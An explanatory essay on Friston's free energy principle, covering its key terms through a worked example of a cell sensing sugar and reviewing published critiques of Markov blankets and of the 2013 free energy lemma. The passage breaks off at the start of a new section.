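# The free energy principle's claim that self-maintaining systems embody models of their environment

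## The claim and the terms needed to state it

The free energy principle is a theory of how organized things persist. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first developed it for the brain and has since extended it to anything that lasts and has a boundary. It claims that if a system keeps to a characteristic range of states while staying separate from its surroundings, one can describe what happens inside it as inference about what is outside. For example, the inside of a cell is in contact with the membrane but not with the sugar in the surrounding water. The chemistry inside varies with the state of the membrane, and an observer can read that chemistry as a running estimate of how much sugar is outside. Such an estimate presupposes some account of how sugar affects membranes, so the observer may say that the cell embodies a model of its environment. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic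 organ*, apply this description to systems ranging from a process at a single synapse to a whole person.

### From the cortex to every "thing"

The underlying idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who held that perceiving is an unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. Helmholtz also introduced the physical quantity called free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators later realized that approximate inference in machine learning amounts to optimizing a quantity with the same mathematical form. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) identifies another precursor in cybernetics, Conant and Ashby's 1970 thesis that every good regulator of a system must be a model of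 that system.

*A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) started from the assumption that evolution has shaped the sensory brain to infer the causes of changes in its input. *Free-energy and the brain* (Friston and Stephan, 2007) concluded more generally that a system's state and structure encode a probabilistic model of its environment. The argument in those years was that a living thing must resist the drift toward disorder to survive. It cannot calculate its own disorder, but it could calculate its variational free energy, a number that is high when sensory input is improbable or when its guess about the causes of that input is poor. By keeping that number low, a brain would keep itself within the states in which it can live.

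The free energy principle originally held that biological systems must minimize free energy because they could not exist otherwise. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, found this somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists "will appear to minimize free energy". The new claim covers everything with a suitable boundary, not just organisms. It also replaces "must" with "will appear to", so it concerns how existing things look under a certain description rather than what organisms have to do.

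Friston's 2013 paper included a simulation of 128 moving particles, each with its own chaotic chemistry and able to affect only its near neighbours. The particles settled into a cluster. Friston picked out the eight most interconnected ones as the inside, identified the particles that screened them off, and tested whether the chemistry of the inside predicted the movements of the 82 particles outside. For five of the 82, the prediction was stronger than the best result from a control in which the external record ran backwards. When Friston then stopped members of the cluster from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the cluster disintegrated. These results show that inside and outside vary together and that interactions within the cluster help to preserve it, but not that the inside predicts the outside in any richer sense. Friston concedes that the inside might be causing the outside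 movements as much as registering them.

*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) expanded the scope again, attempting a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. The monograph treats quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as limiting cases and adds a "Bayesian mechanics" for things whose insides matter to their behaviour. In a footnote, Friston calls it a long and over-inclusive exercise in self-teaching.

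Millidge and colleagues cite a detailed 2020 critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai of the technical conditions behind the central result, and a reply from Friston's group. A series of papers between 2021 and 2023 rebuilt the derivation, and the later ones used whole paths through time instead of momentary states. Millidge and colleagues judged in 2021 that the intuitions and basic logic had stayed roughly constant since 2013, so it makes sense to speak of one argument with several mathematical versions.

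### The terms

The theory starts with a noisy dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes partly by rule and partly at random. This can be written as ẋ = f(x) + ω, where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, f(x) is the part of that rate determined by the current state, and ω is the random part. For a microscopic bead on a weak spring in water, f(x) describes the spring's pull toward a resting point, and ω describes the knocks from water molecules.

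If we film the bead for an hour and plot the share of time it spends at each position, we get a bell curve around the resting point. A second hour gives the same curve, although the bead never stops moving. This unchanging distribution is called the steady-state density. A stiffer spring makes it narrower, and harder kicks make it wider.

The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p(x). A state with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprisal of about 4.6. The term refers only to rarity, so a bead far out on its spring is in a high-surprisal state even though it feels no surprise. The long-run average of surprisal is the entropy, which measures how widely a system spreads over its possible states. A system with low average surprisal therefore keeps returning to a few of them.

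The remaining terms come from the theory of inference, and some invented numbers for the cell illustrate them. Let η be the external state (sugar nearby or not), b the state of the boundary (a receptor in the membrane, on or off) and μ the internal chemistry. Suppose sugar is nearby 80 percent of the time. This is the prior, the probability of a cause before any evidence. Suppose the receptor is on 90 percent of the time when sugar is nearby and 20 percent of the time when it is not. These are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each possible cause.

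Now the receptor switches off. The probability of sugar and an "off" reading together is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability of no sugar and an "off" reading together is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probability of sugar therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.16), or one third. This revised probability is called the posterior.

A generative model is the joint distribution p(η, b), the prior multiplied by the likelihood. It is called generative because one can use it to generate data, by drawing a cause at random and then a reading given that cause. A statistician has to write such a model down, but in Friston's 2013 derivation the steady-state density of the system and its surroundings supplies the joint distribution. The 80 percent in the example is therefore how often the cell has sugar nearby, and no part of the cell needs to record it.

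The theory compares two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p), where the sum runs over all the possibilities. It is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. If the cell's chemistry encodes a probability of 0.5 for sugar when the correct posterior is one third, the divergence is 0.06. If the chemistry still encodes the prior of 0.8, the divergence is 0.46.

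Variational free energy puts surprisal and divergence together:

F = −ln p(b) + KL[q(η) ‖ p(η|b)]

Here q(η) is the belief that the internal state encodes, where "belief" means only a probability distribution over external states. Since the divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal of b. For the cell with its receptor off, the numbers come out like this:

| Encoded probability of sugar | Surprisal of "off" | Divergence from the posterior | F |
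|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.43 | 0.46 | 1.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.49 |
| 0.33 | 1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |

The cell can lower F to 1.43 by revising its beliefs, but no further. To lower it more, the cell has to change the reading, for instance by swimming until the receptor comes on, since an "on" reading has a surprisal of only 0.27. Friston calls this combination of revising beliefs and acting on the world active inference. The formula contains no term for what is good for the cell. An "on" reading has low surprisal because it is common for this cell, and linking that to staying alive requires the further assumption that a living thing's common states are the ones in which it can live.

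Authors define surprisal differently. Friston (2013) includes the internal states as well as the boundary, while Kenny includes only the incoming sensory data.

F is useful because one can calculate it without first finding the surprisal. It equals the average of −ln p(η, b) under the belief q, minus the entropy of q, so calculating it requires only the generative model and the belief. Finding the surprisal directly would mean summing over every possible state of the outside world, which is easy with two states but infeasible with a realistic number. Machine learning engineers use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound. Kenny derives a working scheme for perception and action from standard methods of this sort, without appealing to the free energy principle. The success of these methods in engineering is therefore not evidence for Friston's claim about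 cells.

Variational free energy also differs from the free energy of thermodynamics. Helmholtz free energy measures, in joules, how much of a system's energy can do physical work, such as pushing a piston. Both quantities have the form of an energy minus an entropy term, but the "energy" in F is the negative logarithm of a probability, and F measures how well a belief and a boundary state fit a generative model. The two quantities need not change together, even in the same organism. A cell that swims toward sugar may lower its F, but it burns fuel to do so. Millidge and colleagues point out that living things need a constant influx of energy to hold their steady state.

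### Knowledge and correlation

The claim bears on a question that can be stated without the mathematics: which physical facts make a region of matter contain knowledge, and not just correlate with other matter? Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, and asks what would make it true, at the level of physics, that knowledge is accumulating in one region of it. Flint wants an answer that does not take agents or computers as basic ingredients, and that would work equally well for a region of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. The question matters for AI because people want to find out what a trained model knows, regardless of what it outputs. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

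Mutual information is an obvious candidate. It is the amount by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the cell example, the uncertainty about whether sugar is present is 0.72 bits, and observing the receptor reduces this by about 0.28 bits on average. The measure is precise, applies to any two physical things, and does not depend on how the information is stored.

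Flint's counterexample is a rock in orbit around the Earth. Photons that have bounced off the Earth strike the rock and leave subatomic traces on its surface, which Rohin Shah, in a comment on Flint's essay, describes as changes to the properties of specific electrons. As the traces build up, the rock acquires enormous mutual information with human affairs. If mutual information were knowledge, the rock would know a great deal about human affairs, but it seems clear that it knows nothing.

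A commenter, duck_master, accepted that the rock has this knowledge when considered as a quantum object, but not when considered at everyday scale, where the fine traces disappear. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. That objection seems right, since a test that everything passes cannot help anyone find out what a particular object knows. Using a coarser description does not solve the problem either. Flint considers counting only the digital states of a machine, the ones and zeros, and ignoring the physics underneath. By that measure, a computer that merely records everything it observes acquires more knowledge than a person who cannot recall the raw observations but can build models from them and act.

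In the discussion under the essay, Flint says that the missing ingredient is something like readiness for action. This is hard to define, and a simple format does not guarantee it. Notches in a piece of wood can be a very simple record of the moon's track over many nights and still give their owner less to act on than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics.

The free energy principle looks like a possible source of the missing condition. Friston's argument concerns systems that keep themselves going, and it relates their internal states to the outside through a belief that should match a posterior. The traces on the rock appear to do neither job: they contribute nothing to the rock's survival, and nothing revises them in the light of evidence. But the rock does persist, for far longer than any cell, and it has a surface. A search for statistical dependence, like the one in Friston's soup, would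 not tell the rock and the cell apart. Whether anything else in the theory can do so depends on an argument with four steps, in this order:

1. Persistence: a system that lasts has a steady-state density, so it visits some states often and others hardly ever.
2. Boundary: a set of variables, the Markov blanket, stands between the inside and the outside and carries all the influence that passes between them.
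3. Beliefs: for each state of the boundary there is a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and this pairing lets an observer read the internal state as encoding a probability distribution over what is outside.
4. Model: those beliefs count as correct only relative to some joint distribution over causes and observations, and Friston takes the system to embody that distribution as its model of the environment.

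## How persistence is turned into a steady state with a boundary

### From lasting to a steady state

A cell that is alive after an hour has kept its acidity, saltiness and stock of fuel within narrow limits. Friston's argument begins with facts like this but needs a stronger assumption. It treats the cell and its surroundings as one noisy system and assumes that this system has a steady-state density p(x), where x lists the external, sensory, active and internal states. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) goes through Friston's 2013 derivation step by step and identifies this as its starting assumption. The assumption is called ergodicity, which means that over a long enough run the system spends a fixed share of its time in each region of its possible states.

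This density has to include the environment because it also serves as the generative model, and a density over the cell's insides alone would contain no external causes. But including the environment requires a much stronger assumption than that the cell lasts. If sugar is near the cell 80 percent of the time this month, it has to be there 80 percent of the time next month too. If the pond is slowly drying out, there may be no such fixed percentage, even if the cell is coping well.

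A further difficulty is that a cell can die but cannot come back to life. If we let the system run until its statistics stop changing, the resulting density describes a dead cell. Friston needs the density for the living cell, which can hold only approximately, over a period long enough for the cell to go through its usual states many times but short compared with its life. Such approximations are common and legitimate in physics, but someone has to choose the period, and the density does not follow from the cell's persistence alone.

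### The two parts of the flow

Suppose we grant the steady-state density. We can then rewrite the rule-governed part of the system's motion, f(x), in terms of it. Let ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) be the surprisal of the whole state, and let ∇ℑ be its gradient, the direction in which surprisal climbs most steeply. In the simplest case,

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) call the Γ part dissipative and the Q part conservative. Γ is the strength of the noise, and −Γ∇ℑ is a drift down the slope of surprisal, toward more probable states. If the positions of the bead on its spring form a bell curve with variance v, its surprisal is x²/2v plus a constant, the gradient is x/v, and the drift is −Γx/v, which is the pull of the spring. The bell curve stays the same because the spring pulls the bead's positions in as fast as the noise spreads them out.

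Q makes the system circulate. It is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that the entry linking variable 1 to variable 2 is minus the entry linking variable 2 to variable 1, so multiplying the gradient by Q always gives a vector at right angles to the gradient. If the bead moves in two dimensions, its surprisal might at some point rise at a rate of 2 toward the east and not at all toward the north. If the off-diagonal entries of Q are q and −q, then Q∇ℑ is a push of size 2q along the north–south line. This push moves the bead along a contour of equal surprisal, to an equally probable state. Gently stirring the water would have this effect, making the bead circle its resting point. At any speed, it would spend the same share of its time at each position as before.

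A description of a living thing has to include the circulating part. At thermal equilibrium, every change happens as often as its reverse, and Q is zero. A cell's metabolism runs round its cycles in one direction, so Q is not zero. This circulation matters a great deal for the boundary.

f and the noise together determine p, and the formula only recovers f from p, so it doesn't prove that the system seeks out probable states. At this stage, "minimizing surprisal" is a redescription of whatever the system does. The bead is usually found in certain positions because the spring pulls it there, and the spring would pull the same way whether or not anyone had computed a density.

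Biehl and colleagues note that the standard derivation of this redescription assumes Gaussian noise with no memory. They also note that Q and Γ can vary from state to state in a nonlinear system, in which case the simple formula may hold only approximately. Heins and Da Costa give a more general version that subtracts a correction term, Λ, which vanishes when Q and Γ are constant.

### Two definitions of a boundary

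Nothing in the account so far separates the cell from the pond. The theory needs a Markov blanket to do that, and its literature defines the term in two ways.

One definition is causal. It restricts which variables can directly influence which:

| Rate of change of | May depend directly on |
|---|---|
| External states η | η, s, a |
| Sensory states s | η, s, a |
| Active states a | s, a, μ |
| Internal states μ | s, a, μ |

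The inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket b, which consists of s and a.

The other definition is statistical. It says that the internal and external states are independent once we know the blanket:

p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a)

For the cell, this means that someone who knows the exact state of the membrane learns nothing more about the sugar by examining the chemistry inside. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives the cell membrane as an intuitive example, along with the sensory receptors and muscles that bound the nervous system. When the steady-state density is a bell curve in several dimensions, the statistical definition is equivalent to the entry linking μ and η in the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) being zero.

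The first definition seems to imply the second, because if inside and outside touch only through the membrane, the membrane should account for everything they have in common. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) recounts that the founding papers of the free energy principle assume blankets arise in this way from sparse connections. Friston's 2019 monograph explicitly claims that the causal condition implies the statistical one.

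Even if the inside of a cell and the water outside interact only through the membrane, they can still be correlated once the membrane's present state is known. Both respond to the membrane over time, the water because the cell acts on it, and the membrane's present state need not contain a record of all its past effects on them. Similarly, two people who read the same newspaper every day will agree about many things that today's issue does not mention, so today's issue alone cannot explain their agreement.

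Biehl and colleagues proved the point with a system of four variables, one of each kind. Left alone, each variable decays at a rate of 1, and every influence between variables that the table permits has a strength of −2/3. The external and internal variables don't directly influence each other, but they stay correlated even when we hold the sensory and active variables fixed. Calculated from the published matrix, this remaining correlation is about 0.15, whereas a statistical blanket requires it to be zero. In the family of systems they examined, if we fix the strength of one coupling, the external and internal variables are conditionally independent only at a few isolated values of the other.

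The implication also fails in the opposite direction, because a statistical blanket can exist without a causal barrier. In a second example, the permitted influences have a strength of −1/2, and each of the forbidden routes carries a direct influence of about −0.08. That is exactly the strength needed to cancel the unwanted correlation, so inside and outside are independent given the boundary even though each directly influences the other.

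### When a causal barrier is enough

Heins and Da Costa, who were commenting on a related study of linear systems by Aguilera and colleagues, accept that missing influences do not guarantee a blanket. Their contribution is to work out when they do, for systems whose steady-state density is Gaussian. In the linear case the whole matter comes down to a short equation:

J = (Q − Γ)H

J records which variables influence which others. H records the curvature of the surprisal, and a zero in H means that two variables are independent given all the others. If there is no circulation and the noise in each variable is independent, every row of J is a rescaled row of H, so the zeros fall in the same places and the two definitions of a boundary agree. With circulation, a row of J can combine several rows of H, so a pair of variables can have a zero in one matrix but not the other. The two definitions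 can therefore disagree in systems away from equilibrium, which include every living thing.

Heins and Da Costa then assume what the literature calls the canonical form of the flow. Circulation may link external states with sensory ones, and active states with internal ones, but may not cross between these two pairs. (In the first example from Biehl and colleagues it does cross, linking external with active and sensory with internal.) Given this form and no direct influence between inside and outside, a statistical blanket exists exactly when

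Q<sub>ηs</sub> H<sub>sμ</sub> = 0

The circulation that links the outside to the senses, multiplied by the statistical dependence between the senses and the inside, must be zero.

The easiest way to satisfy this is to rule out all circulation between the four groups of variables. But Biehl and colleagues had already shown that if no circulation links the blanket to either side, and the causal condition also holds, then sensory states cannot directly influence internal states and active states cannot directly influence external ones. The variables form a chain running from external to sensory to active to internal. It is hard to see why anyone would call a variable "sensory" if it does not directly affect the internal states of the system that is supposed to be sensing.

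In a large system where each part interacts only with its neighbours, most entries of Q and H are zero. Two long lists made up mostly of zeros rarely have nonzero entries in the same place, so the product vanishes with high probability. Heins and Da Costa suggest that this may hold for neighbouring particles or for animals moving in a group. For nonlinear systems, they also require that the circulation between two variables not depend on any third variable.

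Future work has to establish whether real systems meet these conditions, and the answer depends on what one assumes about how those systems are put together. The argument seems reasonable for molecules in a membrane, but it is less obviously right for a brain, where long fibres connect distant regions. In either case, the claim that the system has a blanket at steady state is a hypothesis that needs to be tested for that system, and the system's persistence is not enough to confirm it.

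### Keeping the whole history

Later versions of the theory condition on the blanket's whole history, because its state at one moment can leave out past events that still correlate inside with outside. Beck and Ramstead (2025) explain in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that once we know the boundary's full path, we can treat it as a known force driving two separate systems, so observing one gives us no information about the other. In the four-variable example, inside and outside have a leftover correlation of 0.15 given only the boundary's present state, but none given its whole history, as long as the two sides started out uncorrelated and their noises are independent.

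The guarantee depends on splitting the boundary into sensory and active states. Beck and Ramstead write their general equations with a single undivided set of boundary variables, which the inside and the outside may both influence, and the claim is too strong for that case. A rope with a flag at its middle shows why. Two people pull on opposite ends, and neither can see the other. If we know how the flag moved, we know the difference between their pulls, so learning that the person on the left pulled hard lets us infer that the person on the right did too. Knowing the boundary's history can correlate the inside and the outside in the same way, even if they were otherwise independent. Friston's causal condition avoids this because it lets external states influence only sensory states and internal states only active ones.

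Moving to histories means the theory no longer needs a steady state, so it can cover things that grow, drift or burn out. The boundary also follows from the causal structure, without special conditions on circulation. Beck and Ramstead intend the theory to apply to flames and lightning bolts.

But a lightning bolt lasts only a fraction of a second, so if it qualifies, this part of the argument no longer depends on persistence. The change also replaces the steady-state density, which was to serve as the generative model, with a distribution over entire histories. To screen off the inside of a cell from the outside, an observer now needs a complete record of what happened at the membrane. Beck and Ramstead stress that a system with a blanket over histories does not in general have one at steady state, so results about one kind of blanket do not automatically apply to the other.

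### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

All of this assumes that someone has already sorted the variables into internal, external and boundary. Who does the sorting?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show random variables as nodes and their dependencies as arrows. The blanket of a node consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its arrows lead to) and the other parents of those children. Using the blanket reduces the work of a calculation. In one network with 18 hidden variables, the blanket of a chosen variable has six members, so an approximate calculation about that variable can ignore the remaining eleven. People who do such calculations don't treat the blanket as a physical boundary.

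Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call a blanket in this sense, which is part of a scientist's model, a Pearl blanket. They use the term Friston blanket for what many writers on the free energy principle have in mind, a real boundary in the world between an organism and its environment. In their view, writers shift from the first sense to the second and wrongly treat the second as having the mathematical support of the first. A Friston blanket can be used to settle philosophical questions, such as where a mind ends, but only with premises that the mathematics does not supply.

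Bruineberg and colleagues' leading example is Friston's simulated soup. To find the boundary of a cluster of particles in the soup, Friston built a network that recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically. The particles also exerted mechanical forces on each other, but Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the network left these out without any stated reason. Friston also had to specify how many particles to count as internal before the procedure could find a Markov blanket around them. In any network, each node has its own blanket, so we have to decide what is inside before we can calculate the boundary.

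They make a similar point with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor decides to test the reflex and strikes the knee with a hammer, which makes neurons in the spine fire and the leg kick. The patient can also send a command from the cortex to the same spinal neurons. If the cortical command is the internal state, its blanket contains the patient's intention, which is its parent, and the spinal neurons, which are its child. But the blanket also contains the hammer, which is another parent of the spinal neurons, so the doctor's hammer counts as part of the patient's boundary. The hammer is included because, as with the rope and the flag, once we know that the spinal neurons fired, learning whether the hammer struck changes how likely it is that the cortex sent a command.

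We could object that this network is too crude, because the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add those steps, the signal from the muscle replaces the hammer in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues would agree, and they would say the problem is that redrawing the diagram moved the boundary even though nothing in the patient's leg changed.

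Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, which has different properties in different mathematical settings. Pearl's setting is static inference, and Friston's is systems that change over time. Ramstead compares the blanket to the number 1, which is the same number in the whole numbers and the real numbers, even though only the real numbers have infinitely many others between 1 and 2. Ramstead adds that the free energy principle does not require believing that blankets are real edges. Scientists can propose a boundary for an organism as part of a model, test how well the model accounts for the data, and improve it.

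The first half of this reply does little to answer Bruineberg and colleagues, who can grant that the formal object is the same and still ask what justifies identifying it with the edge of an organism. The second half is a good defense but concedes a lot. If the boundary is part of a useful model that scientists have made, then so is everything that depends on the boundary, including the statement that the cell infers its surroundings. That statement may be fruitful, but it is no longer a discovery about cells that would hold whether or not anyone modeled them.

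In their commentary *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome Bruineberg and colleagues' warning against treating a modeling tool as a real boundary, but see a continuous range of interpretations rather than two. *There is no "inference within a model"* is more pessimistic than the paper it comments on. It argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head.

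### Letting an algorithm find the boundary

A boundary would look less like a modeler's choice if a computer could find it in raw data. Beck and Ramstead set out to build a program that does this. They concede that the problem is hard, because at any instant every microscopic element of a system has a blanket of some kind, and the number of possible blankets grows explosively with the number of elements. Many writers have narrowed the possibilities by requiring that a thing keep the same parts over time. Beck and Ramstead object that this requirement excludes a flame, which moves along a fuse and consumes new material as it goes, but allows any arbitrary stretch of the fuse to count as a thing.

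They instead look for the partition that gives the simplest account of how everything moves. The program receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles. It labels each element as internal, boundary or external at each moment. An element's label can change, but it can't go from internal to external without first being part of the boundary. The program also fits a small set of large-scale variables for each of the three groups. The inside and the outside can affect each other only through the boundary, and each element's behaviour has to follow from the large-scale variables for its current label.

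To fit the model, the program estimates the labels given the large-scale variables, then the large-scale variables given the labels, then updates the rules of motion, and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity.

They tried it on four simulated systems.

Newton's cradle is the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes a knock from one end to the other. The simulation had five balls, with up to three pulled aside at the start. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket picked out an object centred on the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new program most often labeled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. A ball belonged to the boundary only just after a sudden jolt, so most of the time the boundary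 was empty. In the program's second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, and the moving balls were the object on one side and the environment on the other.

The burning fuse was a line of fuel particles with a supply of oxygen. Beck and Ramstead trained the program on 200 simulated flames, some of which flickered and some of which went out. In the best-scoring solutions, the object was the flame, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone. Some runs made the burned part of the fuse the object, but these scored lower. Surprisingly, the large-scale variable for the inside tracked how much heat the flame was releasing and had little to do with the flame's position, which was tracked by the variable for the outside. This result is awkward for the claim that the inside of a flame carries a model of its surroundings, since here it is more natural to say that the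 surroundings carry a model of the flame. Beck and Ramstead accept this and observe that the mathematics treats the two sides symmetrically.

The Lorenz attractor is a standard example of chaos, in which a single point loops around one centre for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other. The program labeled the point "object" when it was near the left centre, "environment" when it was near the right one, and "boundary" in between. A single point has no inside or outside, so the labels mark phases of its motion. Beck and Ramstead suggest one could read the result as a single object changing identity as it passes through a transition.

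The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles that attract and repel each other form something that looks like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating, whip-like arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the program used five: the initial disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles moved between the nucleus and the membrane, and their labels kept changing. Recovering this much structure without a prior description of it is impressive, but the setup was designed to find parts, and the program did not identify the whole cell as an object.

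The labels mostly match what a person would pick out, which was one of the stated aims. The program is less good at prediction. It assumes linear rules, so it treats any nonlinear effect as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon become uniformly uncertain. Beck and Ramstead say it cannot reliably forecast what a system will do.

Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". To choose among the possible partitions, one has to appeal to simplicity, which is a criterion from outside the free energy principle. In Newton's cradle, for example, the same five balls following the same rules gave two sensible partitions with different boundaries. Beck and Ramstead also say that good labels are useful for prediction and compression and need not have any deeper significance. A blanket understood this way is very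 close to what Bruineberg and colleagues call a Pearl blanket.

Writers on the free energy principle usually say that things minimize surprisal. In Beck and Ramstead's version, calling something an object of a certain type minimizes the observer's surprisal. That seems a good reason to draw a boundary around a cell, but it concerns the observer's success and would hold even if the cell contained no information about anything.

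### Organisms that survive by changing

The objections so far concern the boundary, but the philosopher Kathryn Nave attacks the first step, the idea that to survive is to stay the same in some statistical sense. Nave made this case in a doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), and extended it in a 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book disputes the claim that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Nave argues that organisms are, in the words of MIT Learn's page on the book (2026), inherently unstable, and not just complicated stable systems.

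Nave compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors and balances supply against demand to hold the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. In a weak sense it depends on its own success, because it runs on electricity from the grid. But if the power fails, its transistors and copper wires do not fall apart, and if someone restores the supply a year later, it will carry on as before. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane break down all the time. Only its metabolism rebuilds them, and the metabolism cannot run without them. If the process stops for long enough, there is nothing left to restart. Both systems hold certain quantities steady, so a theory that describes only this steadiness will not capture the difference between them.

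One objection is that organisms constantly replace their material, so there is no fixed set of parts for a blanket to surround. A separate objection is that organisms depend on what Nave calls "unprestatable change in our space of possible behaviours". Defining a steady-state density requires a list of possible states, fixed in advance, and rules that do not change. But if a bacterium picks up a gene that lets it digest a sugar it could not use before, a description of its life must now include that sugar, which was not on the old list. Nave argues that no fixed set of equations could capture a system that keeps changing in this way.

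Beck and Ramstead have a good answer to the first objection. In their scheme, a boundary isn't tied to particular matter. The edge of a flame is wherever burning fuel meets unburned fuel, and it can travel the length of a fuse while every particle in it changes. Likewise, a cell keeps its boundary as it replaces its membrane molecule by molecule. They say their simulations resolve the debate, which seems fair with respect to the turnover of material.

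The second objection is harder, and the best reply to it is to give up the steady state. A distribution over whole histories can include histories in which an organism grows, learns or acquires new abilities, so the theory need not imply that a living thing always does the same things. This is an improvement, but the distribution still ranges over a fixed set of possible histories, and Nave argued that nobody can write down that set in advance. A defender could choose a description so fine that nothing falls outside it, such as the positions and velocities of all the molecules, so that new abilities would be new arrangements of the same variables. But this description would fit the molecules equally well after the organism had died, so deciding which arrangements count as the living organism would again depend on the observer's search for a simple partition.

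When the simulated cell's membrane developed arms, the program gave it a new label, as if another object had replaced it. A person watching would say that a single membrane had changed shape. That description requires an account of what makes the earlier and later membranes the same thing, and neither the Markov blanket nor the preference for simple descriptions provides one.

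## How internal states come to be read as beliefs

To read the chemistry inside a cell as a belief about sugar, an observer needs not only a steady state and a boundary but also a rule that assigns each internal state a probability distribution over external states. Those distributions must be roughly correct. When the cell's receptor is off, the correct probability of sugar is one third, so the rule should give sugar a probability near one third for the internal states that occur with the receptor off. In a 2013 paper, Friston tried to prove that a system with a steady state and a Markov blanket always has such a rule, a result called the free energy lemma. The proof fails, and later work replaced the lemma with a weaker claim that is easier to prove.

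### The 2013 lemma

Biehl and colleagues break the argument into six steps:

1. Write the system's motion in terms of surprisal, f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ.
2. Apply this to the internal and active states. External states do not influence them directly, so we can average the external states out and use ℑ(s, a, μ), the surprisal of the system without its surroundings. Friston also drops any circulation between different groups of variables.
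3. Assert that there is a belief q(η|μ), depending only on the internal state, such that the motion stays the same if F replaces ℑ(s, a, μ). Here F = ℑ(s, a, μ) + KL[q(η|μ) ‖ p(η|s, a, μ)].
4. Infer that the KL term has no effect on the motion, so it has zero slope with respect to a and μ.
5. Infer from the zero slope that the divergence is as small as it can be, and therefore that q equals the posterior.
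6. Conclude that the internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

Step 3 is the lemma. The 2013 paper presents steps 4 and 5 as the lemma's proof, but they only derive what would follow if a suitable q existed, without showing that one does.

Biehl and colleagues give a very simple system in which no such q exists. Every variable decays at a rate of 1, and the only influence between variables is that the active state a pushes the external state η with a strength of 1/2. For example, a could be the rate at which a cell releases acid, and η the acidity of the water. The system meets both definitions of a boundary. Its posterior for η is a bell curve centred on a/4, so it shifts whenever a changes. But q depends only on μ, so it can't shift with a. The divergence between the two therefore changes with a, which violates step 4. In linear systems of this kind,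 the lemma can hold only if the active states carry no information about the outside beyond what the sensory and internal states carry. This condition excludes most systems whose actions have any effect.

A second system satisfies the lemma but breaks step 5. Its four variables form a chain, external to sensory to active to internal, and neighbours influence each other equally with a strength of 1/2. The posterior for η is now a bell curve with variance 1 centred on s/2. Suppose we pick a belief that ignores the evidence, a bell curve with variance 1 centred on a fixed number m. Its divergence from the posterior is ½(m − s/2)². This doesn't depend on a or μ, so its slope with respect to both is zero and the lemma holds. Step 5 wrongly takes the zero slope to mean that the divergence is at its minimum. If m is 10 and s is 0, the divergence is 50, compared with 0.46 for the cell that ignored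 its receptor.

Letting q depend on the boundary as well as on the internal state would not fix this. The 2013 paper may already include that dependence and omit it from the notation, as statisticians often omit the observed data when they write q. But we could then define q to be the posterior, which would make the divergence zero everywhere, F equal to the surprisal, and the lemma trivially true. If b is a Markov blanket, the posterior depends on b alone, so the "belief" would depend only on the state of the membrane, whatever the chemistry inside the cell was doing.

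Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to an early version of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accept some of the criticisms but deny that any of them undermines the principle. They say the lemma can be read in two ways. If we stipulate that q is the posterior, the inference is exact, but we have not specified how the internal states encode it. If we instead choose a particular form for q, such as a bell curve, the inference is approximate and the divergence need not be zero. They argue that the size of the divergence does not matter, because adding a constant to F does not change its slopes and so does not change the motion.

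That is true of the motion, which was not in dispute. A belief centred on 10 regardless of the evidence is a bad belief even though it has no effect on how the four-variable chain moves. Friston and colleagues also concede that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. Their better reply is that the critique addresses an outdated version of the theory, in which the belief at any moment depends on the system's internal state at that moment.

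### The most likely internal state

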